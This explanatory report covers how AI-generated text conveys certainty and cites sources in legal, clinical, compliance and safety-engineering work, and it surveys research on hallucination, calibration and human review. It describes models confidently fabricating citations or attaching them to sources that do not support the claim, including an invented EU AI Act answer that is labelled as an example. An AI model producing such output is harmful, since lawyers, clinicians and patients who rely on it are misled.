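# How generative AI output conveys certainty and sourcing in high-stakes professional work

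## How machine-written text signals certainty and sources

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and produces new content from them. Large language models, the generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. Lawyers use them to research and draft briefs, clinicians to get advice on treatment, compliance officers to work out what a regulation requires, and safety engineers to list the ways a machine might hurt someone. In each job, someone has to decide how much to trust the text, usually without time to redo the work behind it.

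Readers base that decision on how sure the writer sounds and what the writer cites. Both are fairly reliable guides when the writer is a colleague. A language model produces confident phrases and references the same way it produces the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that a confident phrase is true or that a reference points to a real source.

### How a model comes to write a false sentence

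Developers build a language model in two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in its opening chapter. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings whenever its predictions are wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Given some text, the finished model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

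In pretraining, a language model learns to produce fluent language from examples that have no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the consequence with spelling and pets' birthdays. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. Pets' birthdays follow no pattern, so no algorithm could learn to predict them from photographs, even with millions of labelled examples. A language model can still write a sentence that gives a pet's birthday, because the form of such a sentence is easy to learn.

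In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind the post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a rough minimum error rate from this. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, whatever the model's design. They reject the popular explanation that the errors come from writing one word at a time, since people also speak one word at a time.

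Professional references, much like birthdays, have a rigid form but nearly arbitrary contents. An American case citation, for example, gives two party names, a volume, a reporter, a page and a year. A model can get this form perfect and still get the contents wrong.

OpenAI and many researchers call the resulting falsehoods hallucinations. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of statistical prediction and warns that it extends to the citations and reasoning a model gives to support its answer. Post-training removes some of these errors but leaves others, partly because common tests score a guess higher than "I don't know". The guesses also tend to be specific. In an example from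 Kalai and colleagues, a model answers "September 30" when the honest reply would be "sometime in autumn". Most readers take an exact date as a sign that somebody looked it up.

### What a hedge and a citation are worth from a colleague

Suppose a junior lawyer writes to a partner that the limitation period is "probably three years, though I haven't checked the amendment". The partner learns roughly how far to trust the claim and that the amendment still needs checking. Linguists call the "probably" a hedge. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) reviews research in which a hedge marks how far a speaker commits to the truth of a statement. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such wording into strengtheners ("I'm certain") and weakeners ("maybe"), and separates both from plain statements, which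 have neither. When a colleague who hedges when unsure makes a plain statement, the lack of a hedge suggests that they checked.

Hedges are imprecise even between people. Readers take "probably" to mean a fuzzy range of probabilities, as Terranova and colleagues stress, and the range varies by reader. Working together narrows the gap, because a partner who has read fifty memos by the same junior has a fair idea of how likely something is when that junior writes "probably".

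A citation works differently because it takes effort. To cite a case properly, a lawyer has to find it and read enough to see that it helps, so the reference is some evidence of work even before anyone checks it. Readers soon stop trusting a colleague who keeps citing cases that hold something else. Some people cite from memory or copy a footnote from someone else's brief, but a colleague who cites a source has normally opened it, and busy readers depend on that.

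A model's statement of how sure it is does not reliably show how likely it is to be right. That statement is generated text like the rest of its output, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it. A reference is also not reliable evidence that the model consulted a source, because a model working from its training alone can write one without opening any document.

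### Terms for certainty, sources and reliance

*Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds to its reader, through its wording, tone or a stated probability. *Internal confidence* is how strongly a model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues draw this distinction under slightly different names in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), and point out that users generally see only the wording.

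*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims and eighty of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. *Linguistic calibration* is the same match when confidence is expressed in words such as "likely" or "certainly". Good calibration does not require high accuracy. A model that states 60% confidence and is right six times in ten is well calibrated, even though it is wrong four times in ten.

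*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. This differs from the match between wording and accuracy, which clinicians and lawyers need. A model could convey its internal confidence perfectly and still mislead readers if that confidence is too high.

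*Source fidelity* is the degree to which cited sources exist and support the claims attached to them. It falls when a text contains *fabricated citations*, which refer to sources that do not exist, or *unsupported citations*, which refer to real sources that do not support the claim. *Citation faithfulness* is whether the model used the cited source to produce the claim. If a model produces a claim without a source and then finds one that supports it, the claim is supported but the citation is unfaithful.

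Many professional tools now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a company's own files, and writes its answer from what it finds. Retrieval gives the model real documents to cite, but the model still generates the sentences that cite them and can misstate what the documents say. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of errors covers models both with and without search.

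The last two terms describe how readers respond to AI output. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error). The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes this standard definition from earlier research on automation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultations, describes a possible commission error in which a clinician follows a model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Blanket suspicion would discard good advice along with bad.

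### An invented compliance answer

The following example is invented, although the law in it is real. A compliance officer at a bank wants to buy a credit-scoring system that counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The officer asks a model what Article 14 of the Act requires on human oversight, and gets this answer:

Article 14(4)(b) requires the supplier to deliver the system in a form that lets the staff overseeing it stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Article 14(4)(a) requires two members of staff to confirm each output separately before the bank acts on it. Article 14(9) requires the bank to keep a record of every override for six years.

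The claim about over-reliance is correct, and the cited paragraph supports it, as the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. (The answer drops the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate", which a careful lawyer would put back.)

The citation for the claim about two members of staff does not support it. Article 14(4)(a) is real, but it concerns the overseers' ability to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor its operation. A later paragraph of the same article contains a two-person rule for certain biometric identification systems, so an officer who half remembers that rule may find the false claim reassuringly familiar.

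The six-year record is a fabrication. Article 14 has no ninth paragraph.

All three claims are on the right subject, specific enough to check, and stated with the same verb and tone, without hedging. Nothing on the page separates the true claim from the false ones, although an officer who remembers the Act well might notice something wrong at the ninth paragraph. The officer also cannot see whether the model's internal confidence dropped as it generated the six-year rule, or whether the software retrieved the Act. Asking the model "are you sure?" would produce more text with the same problem.

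Opening the source exposes both errors, but one takes more work to catch. A search for Article 14(9) finds nothing within a minute. The same search finds Article 14(4)(a), so an officer who checks only that provisions exist would accept the two-person rule attributed to it. To catch that error, someone has to read the paragraph and compare it with the claim. A person or model that does this is a *verifier*. The comparison is easy here because the paragraph is short and clearly doesn't match the claim. With a forty-page judgment or a clinical trial, deciding whether the source supports the claim can take longer than writing the claim did.

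### Where the text goes, and who signs

Most model-written text reaches its final reader under someone else's name. In litigation, a lawyer asks a model for authorities or a draft argument, edits the output, and files it as part of a brief that a lawyer signs. In US federal courts, that signature has long been a certification. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (2023) quotes the rule as adopted in 1937, under which the signing lawyer certified having read the pleading and believing that there was good ground to support it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit expected lawyers to confirm that the authorities they rely on exist and are valid. It added, in a passage reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that this means reading them. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* accepted reliable AI tools as a proper source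 of help, alongside junior lawyers and legal databases, but left lawyers responsible for ensuring that their filings are accurate.

A treatment decision moves faster. A clinician describes a patient to a model and asks about a drug, a dose or the timing of a therapy, or reads a summary of the patient's records that a model has drafted. NIST's example of the danger is a false summary, which could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. The prescribing clinician signs the order, which typically names the drug and the dose but not the advice behind them, so the pharmacist or nurse who acts on it may be unable to tell that a model was involved or what it cited.

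Regulatory filings pass through more hands. An analyst might use a model to summarise a rule and draft a disclosure, a company lawyer might revise the draft, and an executive then signs it. Who signs depends on the filing; the chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify the annual report of a company listed in the United States. They may be several steps removed from the rule that the model summarised. Anyone who edits the draft can delete a "probably", and the executive then reads the claim as a plain statement.

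Engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a system could cause harm before it does. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes teams that use models to draft the standard documents. These include fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it; failure mode and effects analyses (FMEA), which cover what happens if each part of a system fails; and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which look for dangerous departures from normal operation, typically in process plants. The responsible engineer reviews the draft and signs the analysis, though the formalities vary by industry. An independent assessment body then decides whether to certify the system.

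Citations help less here than in law, because much of a hazard analysis rests on engineering judgement and there may be no source to check. Experienced engineers also disagree legitimately. Siddique writes that five of them would draw five different fault trees for the same machine, so a reviewer has no single correct answer to compare the draft with. The worst error may be a hazard that the draft leaves out, because the reviewer then has no wording to assess for confidence and no reference to check. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's list spend most of their effort verifying what is on it.

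## Four views of what needs fixing

The compliance officer in the invented example received one true claim and two false ones, all in the same tone. Four remedies could have prevented the errors or kept them from doing harm. The developer could have trained the model to hedge claims when its internal confidence was low. The software company could have displayed the text of Article 14 beside each claim. The bank could have made the officer read the Act before using the answer. Or a better model might have got all three claims right. Each remedy has serious defenders, and an organisation with a limited budget has to decide which to rely on most.

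### Models should say how sure they are

A lawyer with forty citations to check by five o'clock will check some more thoroughly than others. If all forty sound equally certain, the lawyer has little basis for choosing which. Hedging the weak ones would show where to check most carefully. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who regularly use chatbots, one of whom similarly said that a confidence indicator could help determine "how much research I should put in myself".

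Zhou and colleagues argue that readers take plain statements as a sign of certainty, even from a model that never hedges. They therefore want models to hedge without prompting and to make plain statements only when confident. They also want the threshold for expressing certainty to depend on the work, so that "I'm certain" needs stronger backing in a safety-critical job than in a game. They expect hedging to remain necessary even as models become more accurate.

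*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a hedge is useful only if it leads the reader to a better decision. It defines a text as well calibrated if its readers go on to make well-calibrated predictions. Its main example is a clinician who uses a model's case report to diagnose and treat a patient. If the model is unsure but the report names only Condition A, the clinician treats Condition A. If the report instead gives A an accurate probability, say 60%, and mentions B and C, the clinician can weigh the harm of treating A in a patient who has B, and perhaps order another test first.

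Band and colleagues turn this definition into a training method. A reader, or software standing in for one, uses the model's text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. On average, this reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the real ones, so overstating confidence lowers it. Suppose there are two possible conditions, A and B, and A is the right one 60% of the time. A text that moves the reader from 60% to 99% on A raises the reward by about 0.5 (in natural logarithms) when A is right and lowers it by about 3.7 when B is.

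Refusing to answer is safer than bluffing, but it leaves the reader with no candidate diagnoses. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), the newest full statement of this view, focuses on that drawback. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, each with 60% confidence, and sixty are correct. A developer who wants no errors has to make the model withhold all hundred, including the sixty correct ones. The developer could avoid that loss if the model could tell which individual answers were right, an ability Yona and colleagues call discrimination. They suspect that models may never have enough of it.

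They would instead let the model answer and hedge. They redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, which makes a properly hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They compare this to the trust people place in a good doctor, who doesn't know everything but reliably separates a diagnosis from a hunch. They argue that hedging is still necessary with search tools, because a model has to determine when to search and how much weight to give a retrieved page that conflicts with what it learned in training. They also expect the need to grow as output becomes more sophisticated and harder for users to check.

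Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hedges everything equally can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide what to check. Each hedge therefore has to reflect the model's internal confidence in that particular answer. They respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by saying that a hedge can be small, such as a flag on one date or one line of code.

Honest hedging does not address the harder problem of a model that is internally confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge will remove those errors. They are also the errors a busy professional is most likely to miss. The argument for hedging also concerns short factual questions with clear answers, so it applies less obviously to a fault tree, where five engineers could each defend a different version.

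### Answers should rest on sources the reader can open

Readers who see a confidence score such as "85% confident" have to trust whoever designed the system that produced it, but they can check a cited paragraph by reading it.

Interviews by Warren and colleagues show that users can misread a confidence percentage when it appears alone. They showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during their interview.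 Warren and colleagues point out that a user who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check too little.

Sources caused less confusion. Interviewees described them as proof and as something to click on, and they often treated a confidence indicator as a prompt to look at the evidence rather than as evidence. The interviewees were young lay users. Professionals may be better at interpreting probabilities, but they are no better able to see how a chatbot's maker calculated a score.

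Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou argue from professional standards in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). Their team built a system for checking whether cited web pages support medical answers. They argue that passing a licensing exam doesn't make a model fit for medicine, because medical practice also involves substantiating claims with reliable scientific sources. References, they say, let doctors and patients protect themselves against hallucinations by verifying answers. The US Food and Drug Administration, as they describe it, doesn't regulate websites that strictly report known medical information, but carefully evaluates devices that interpret patient data. A language model mixes established information with ideas that go beyond it, so they think its ability to back up what it produces is very important for regulation too.

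In one of their examples, a model recommended a starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic ones, which send it both ways. A hedge such as a low confidence score might have made a doctor uneasy, but opening the source would have shown the doctor what was wrong.

That only works if people open the source, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they might not when in a rush. They also worried that the chatbot might look up the wrong material, and some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Many preferred to see the relevant excerpt attached to the claim, which removes most of the effort of checking and makes a mismatch easier to notice. The best version of this remedy therefore includes excerpts as well as links. Even that does little for hazard analysis, where there may be no source to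 open.

### The professional and the institution must answer for the text

Many judges have little patience with debates about what the software should have done. In The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Scott Schlegel, a member of the American Bar Association's AI task force, acknowledges that too many lawyers still misunderstand the technology's limits, but he doesn't accept that as an excuse: "Just do your job and read the cases." Zach Warren (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, says lawyers have always had a duty to check every fact and citation.

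The first argument for this position is that a judge, a patient or a regulator can't see how a text was produced and relies on the signature. The person who signed it chose the tool, knows the client or patient, can open the sources, and could lose their licence. If courts excused errors that came from software, the lawyers who checked least would benefit most. A duty on the signer also doesn't depend on how well a particular model hedges or cites, so courts don't have to rewrite it with each new release.

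Institutions share responsibility because they control deadlines, training and review. Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts* reproduces an order against two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, over a brief with AI-generated errors. The order describes the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check citations and the resubmission of a defective brief as collectively reckless. It also faults the firms themselves, which had chances to stop the brief before and after they learned of the problem. A rule aimed only at individual lawyers would not have addressed the firms' failure.

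Doctors make a related argument about judgement. "Physicians have to be in the loop," John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, which Southwick (2026) quotes in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, makes physicians responsible for combining the evidence with each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. On this view, advice that is correct for most patients with a disease can still be wrong for a particular patient, such as one who has already refused the recommended treatment.

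Patients seem to agree. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a study in which US adults chose between kinds of medical visit. They were much more willing to choose an AI system when it was described as being at specialist level or above, but a clinician's presence made them more willing still. The study is good evidence of what reassures patients, but it doesn't show that the clinician catches the AI's errors.

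Two observations count against relying on duty alone. Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that tainted filings persist despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses, though nobody knows how many there would be without these measures. Human oversight also assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that they don't always do so. If they can't, a duty to review determines who is to blame but does much less to protect the patient.

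### Better models are making the problem small

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. He started it to find out whether hallucinations were a real issue. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin thinks they matter less than the publicity suggests and that the number of cases isn't very large, all things considered. He regards hallucinations as mostly a technical issue and attributes a recent fall in his counts largely to better models and tools.

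If he is right, readers who check sources will find fewer errors per hour, though opening each source will take as long as before. At some point, that hour would be better used on the argument or the patient. Blanket distrust also does the most harm when it leads readers to discard a correct diagnosis that nobody else had thought of.

The most ambitious version of this argument comes from medicine, where Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claim that human review will itself start to harm patients. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. He and his co-authors claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing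 chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose practice. They also cite a pattern in studies of people working with machines, in which AI that consistently does better alone than people do alone also does better than the two together.

Much of the support comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts, including physicians, are especially prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Experts who rely on AI can also lose skill, which makes their overrides worse over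 time. Studies have found this loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

Even careful review can add more errors than it removes. In his interview with Southwick, Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes one error in every thousand cases. If a doctor reviews all thousand, always catches the error, and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct answers, the review removes one error and adds about ten. If *p* is the share of answers the AI gets right, review reduces the number of errors only if the doctor fixes wrong answers at more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the rate at which they spoil right ones. That threshold is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

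This arithmetic counts all errors equally, though some do far more harm than others. A doctor who catches one fatal dose and orders ten unnecessary blood tests has probably done more good than harm. The calculation also assumes that the AI is that accurate on the patients in question, and critics have focused on this assumption. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick cites, says the claim that AI may outperform doctors is unproven because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to decades of attempts to improve hospital care, in which better scores on measurable steps often failed to make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so it can't settle how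 AI would do alone. A report by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) adds that AI systems often do worse in environments they weren't designed for.

Emanuel and colleagues concede much of this, including that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, and that current models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. Two of the four authors also have a financial stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in the virtual care company Curai Health, and Neal Khosla runs Curai. The AMA, for its part, represents physicians. The claim about unaided AI has some support elsewhere. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, accepts that AI can beat people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but stresses that such tests don't cover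 all of medical practice.

The override argument is much weaker for citations. Overrides cause harm when the reviewer substitutes one judgement for another, but whether a case exists is a matter of fact. A lawyer who deletes a case that no legal database contains will almost never make the brief less accurate.

### Where the remedies fit together

Most of these people want more than one remedy. Yona and colleagues want models to know more and hedge better. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted confidence indicators that told them when to open the sources. Charlotin, who doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, is testing his own AI tool to help lawyers find them before filing, according to The Star. Emanuel agrees that AI will make mistakes and that somebody has to be responsible for them, but he thinks nobody has yet worked out who.

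Another reason to combine these views is that a doctor who reviews a very accurate AI does harm by changing too many of its correct answers. A well-placed hedge or a readable source could help the doctor leave those answers alone.

Two conflicts remain. First, the AMA wants a physician involved in care, but Emanuel and colleagues expect that involvement to make some kinds of care worse. A hospital that accepts both claims still has to decide who approves prescriptions. Second, if hedges are meant to save readers time, readers must be able to check unhedged claims less. But the Second Circuit expects lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, and a confident answer from a model doesn't change that. Lawyers can use hedges to decide which cases to read first, but they can't skip any case they rely on.

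### The questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and five questions matter most.

1. Does a model's wording track its accuracy? If confident claims are wrong nearly as often as hedged ones, hedges will send busy readers to the wrong places. Good calibration on average isn't enough, since the reader has to choose between individual claims.

2. Do the cited sources support the claims? A real link to a page that supports something else may be worse than no link, because it reassures everyone who doesn't open it. If the sources nearly always do support the claims, on the other hand, opening each one is mostly wasted effort.

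3. Do professionals respond to either signal? Saying that one values sources is easy. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, confidence and source indicators had only small effects on lay people's first impressions of a chatbot. Lawyers and clinicians have more at stake and know more about the subject, but they also have less time and, if Emanuel and colleagues are right, a stronger urge to overrule the machine.

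4. Are failures becoming rarer? Charlotin's database covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Fabricated citations could decline while unsupported ones, which are harder to spot, become more common. His optimism would then be justified for the first kind of error and premature for the second.

5. Is checking feasible? The duty to verify assumes that a competent person can do it in the time available. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that newer models produce more citations per document and draw on less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify. The work of checking a brief could therefore grow even while the share of bad citations in it falls.

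## Does a model's wording match how often it is right?

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three answers were wrong. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT hedged by first noting that the letters can stand for different things, but it then presented its invented phrase as one of the most common meanings.

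### Why trained models sound sure

A freshly pretrained model tends to have well-calibrated internal probabilities, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the confident tone. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for this calibration. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model gives its favoured answers too much probability across the board, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training pushes them down until lowering them further no longer helps. As an illustration, the paper reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, the probability GPT-4 gave an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

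Some of those rewards come from people's preferences. Raters typically compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Zhou and colleagues examined collections of such ratings in 2024 and found that raters marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on those ratings learns to leave out "I think", even when the claim is uncertain. The ratings date from several generations of models ago, so they are better evidence of how the habit began than of how current products behave.

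Benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models, also reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its ten-point scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

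Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the scoring affects what reaches the public. But the scores can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

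Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors and stating the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the test designer chooses. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p* − *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring, under which a model should always guess. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

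The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and that overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A benchmark designer can't anticipate every use, but can state several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for errors rises.

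### Three ways to measure the match

The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group claims by stated confidence and, for each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model drafts 200 claims for a legal memo. It describes 100 of them as "almost certain", which the reader takes to mean 95%, and 80 of those are right. It describes the other 100 as "probably" true, which the reader takes to mean 70%, and 65 of those are right. The gaps between implied confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and each group contains half the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.10. The wording is off by ten percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in both groups,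 but ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

ECE also does not penalise uniform hedging. If a second model gave all 200 claims the same hedge, and the reader took it to mean 72.5% confidence, the model's ECE would be zero, because 145 of the 200 claims are right.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The table adds a third model, which sorts the claims into the same two groups as the first model but describes each group with wording that matches how often its claims are right.

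| How the reader takes the wording | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims at 95%, 100 at 70% | 0.10 | 0.206 |
| All 200 claims at 72.5% | 0 | 0.199 |
| 100 claims at 80%, 100 at 65% | 0 | 0.194 |

The last two models are equally well calibrated, but the one that separates stronger claims from weaker ones has a better Brier score. The advantage is small because 80% and 65% are close.

A third measure is accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer, which is meaningful only alongside the share it answers. If the model in the first row gave only its "almost certain" claims, this accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 80%, but its share of right answers across all 200 questions would fall from 72.5% to 40%. An ordinary leaderboard would show only the fall. The ranking reverses if each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3. Answering everything then scores 145 − 165 = −20,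 while giving only the "almost certain" claims scores 80 − 60 = +20. With a penalty of 9, even those claims lose points overall, because their 80% accuracy is below the 90% needed to break even.

### Turning words into probabilities

These calculations need a number for each phrase, and the simplest way to get one is to ask many people what the phrase means and average their answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychology studies going back to 1967 into a dictionary of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. "Almost certain" is rated 0.92, "very likely" 0.85 and "likely" 0.66. If an answer contains several such phrases, the researchers average their values, because experiments suggest that listeners do much the same.

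Giving each phrase a single average probability hides how much people disagree about what it means. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) therefore treat each phrase as a distribution, a range of probabilities with some more typical than others. In their examples, "maybe" is a symmetrical hump centred on 50%, while "likely" is lopsided, with an average of 80% and most of its weight towards the top. To calculate ECE, they divide the scale from 0 to 100% into a hundred bins and split each claim among them according to its phrase's distribution. A "maybe" claim counts mostly in the middle bins and a little near the edges. If every phrase had a single value, the method would give the ordinary ECE.

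Radiologists often write phrases such as "likely pneumonia" in chest X-ray reports. Wang and colleagues compared these reports with CT reports, which can serve as an answer key because a CT scan shows the chest in more detail. They collected 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with the two scans in each pair no more than 12 hours apart. They took the meanings of the phrases from a survey of 142 radiologists and used a language model to extract the findings and phrases from the reports. On about 150 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model was 97% accurate for X-rays and 91% for CT scans.

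Conditions that the radiologists called "possible" were generally present more often than the word implied, and conditions they called "likely" were present less often. The radiologists were too cautious about common findings such as atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) and too confident about ambiguous ones such as infection. They also differed in which phrases they favoured and how well calibrated they were.

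Wang and colleagues then calculated which wording changes would reduce the error most. For oedema, or excess fluid in the lungs, they recommend writing "may" in many cases where radiologists had written "present" or "likely". These substitutions improved calibration in reports set aside for testing, but the study didn't test whether radiologists could adopt the advice in practice. The answer key is also imperfect because CT reports contain hedges too, and patients who need both scans within 12 hours probably aren't typical. Still, the study shows that expert human wording is also miscalibrated, so perfect calibration would be an unfair standard for a model.

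The choice of dictionary can change a model's score considerably. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on science exam questions. Its ECE was 0.20 with phrases and meanings from a survey of people, but 0.11 with those GPT-4o had proposed itself. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, the figures were 0.37 and 0.26. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the difference still matters when reading calibration claims. Clinicians read "likely" the way people use it, so the survey-based figure is closer to what they would experience.

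### Does the wording match internal confidence?

Better wording can help only with errors that a model states firmly despite low internal confidence. Researchers must estimate internal confidence to find out how common those errors are.

Estimating a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its words takes little compute because it needs only one answer. But the estimate mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. Even if nearly all of a model's probability is on one limitation period, that probability might be divided between "three years", "3 years" and "36 months".

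Resampling, which means asking the same question repeatedly, avoids this problem if the researcher counts how many answers agree in meaning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn. Each date looks like a fact on its own, but together they show that the model had no settled answer.

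Resampling requires computing time for every extra answer and some way to judge whether the answers agree. The answers can also agree and still be wrong, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time and appear highly confident.

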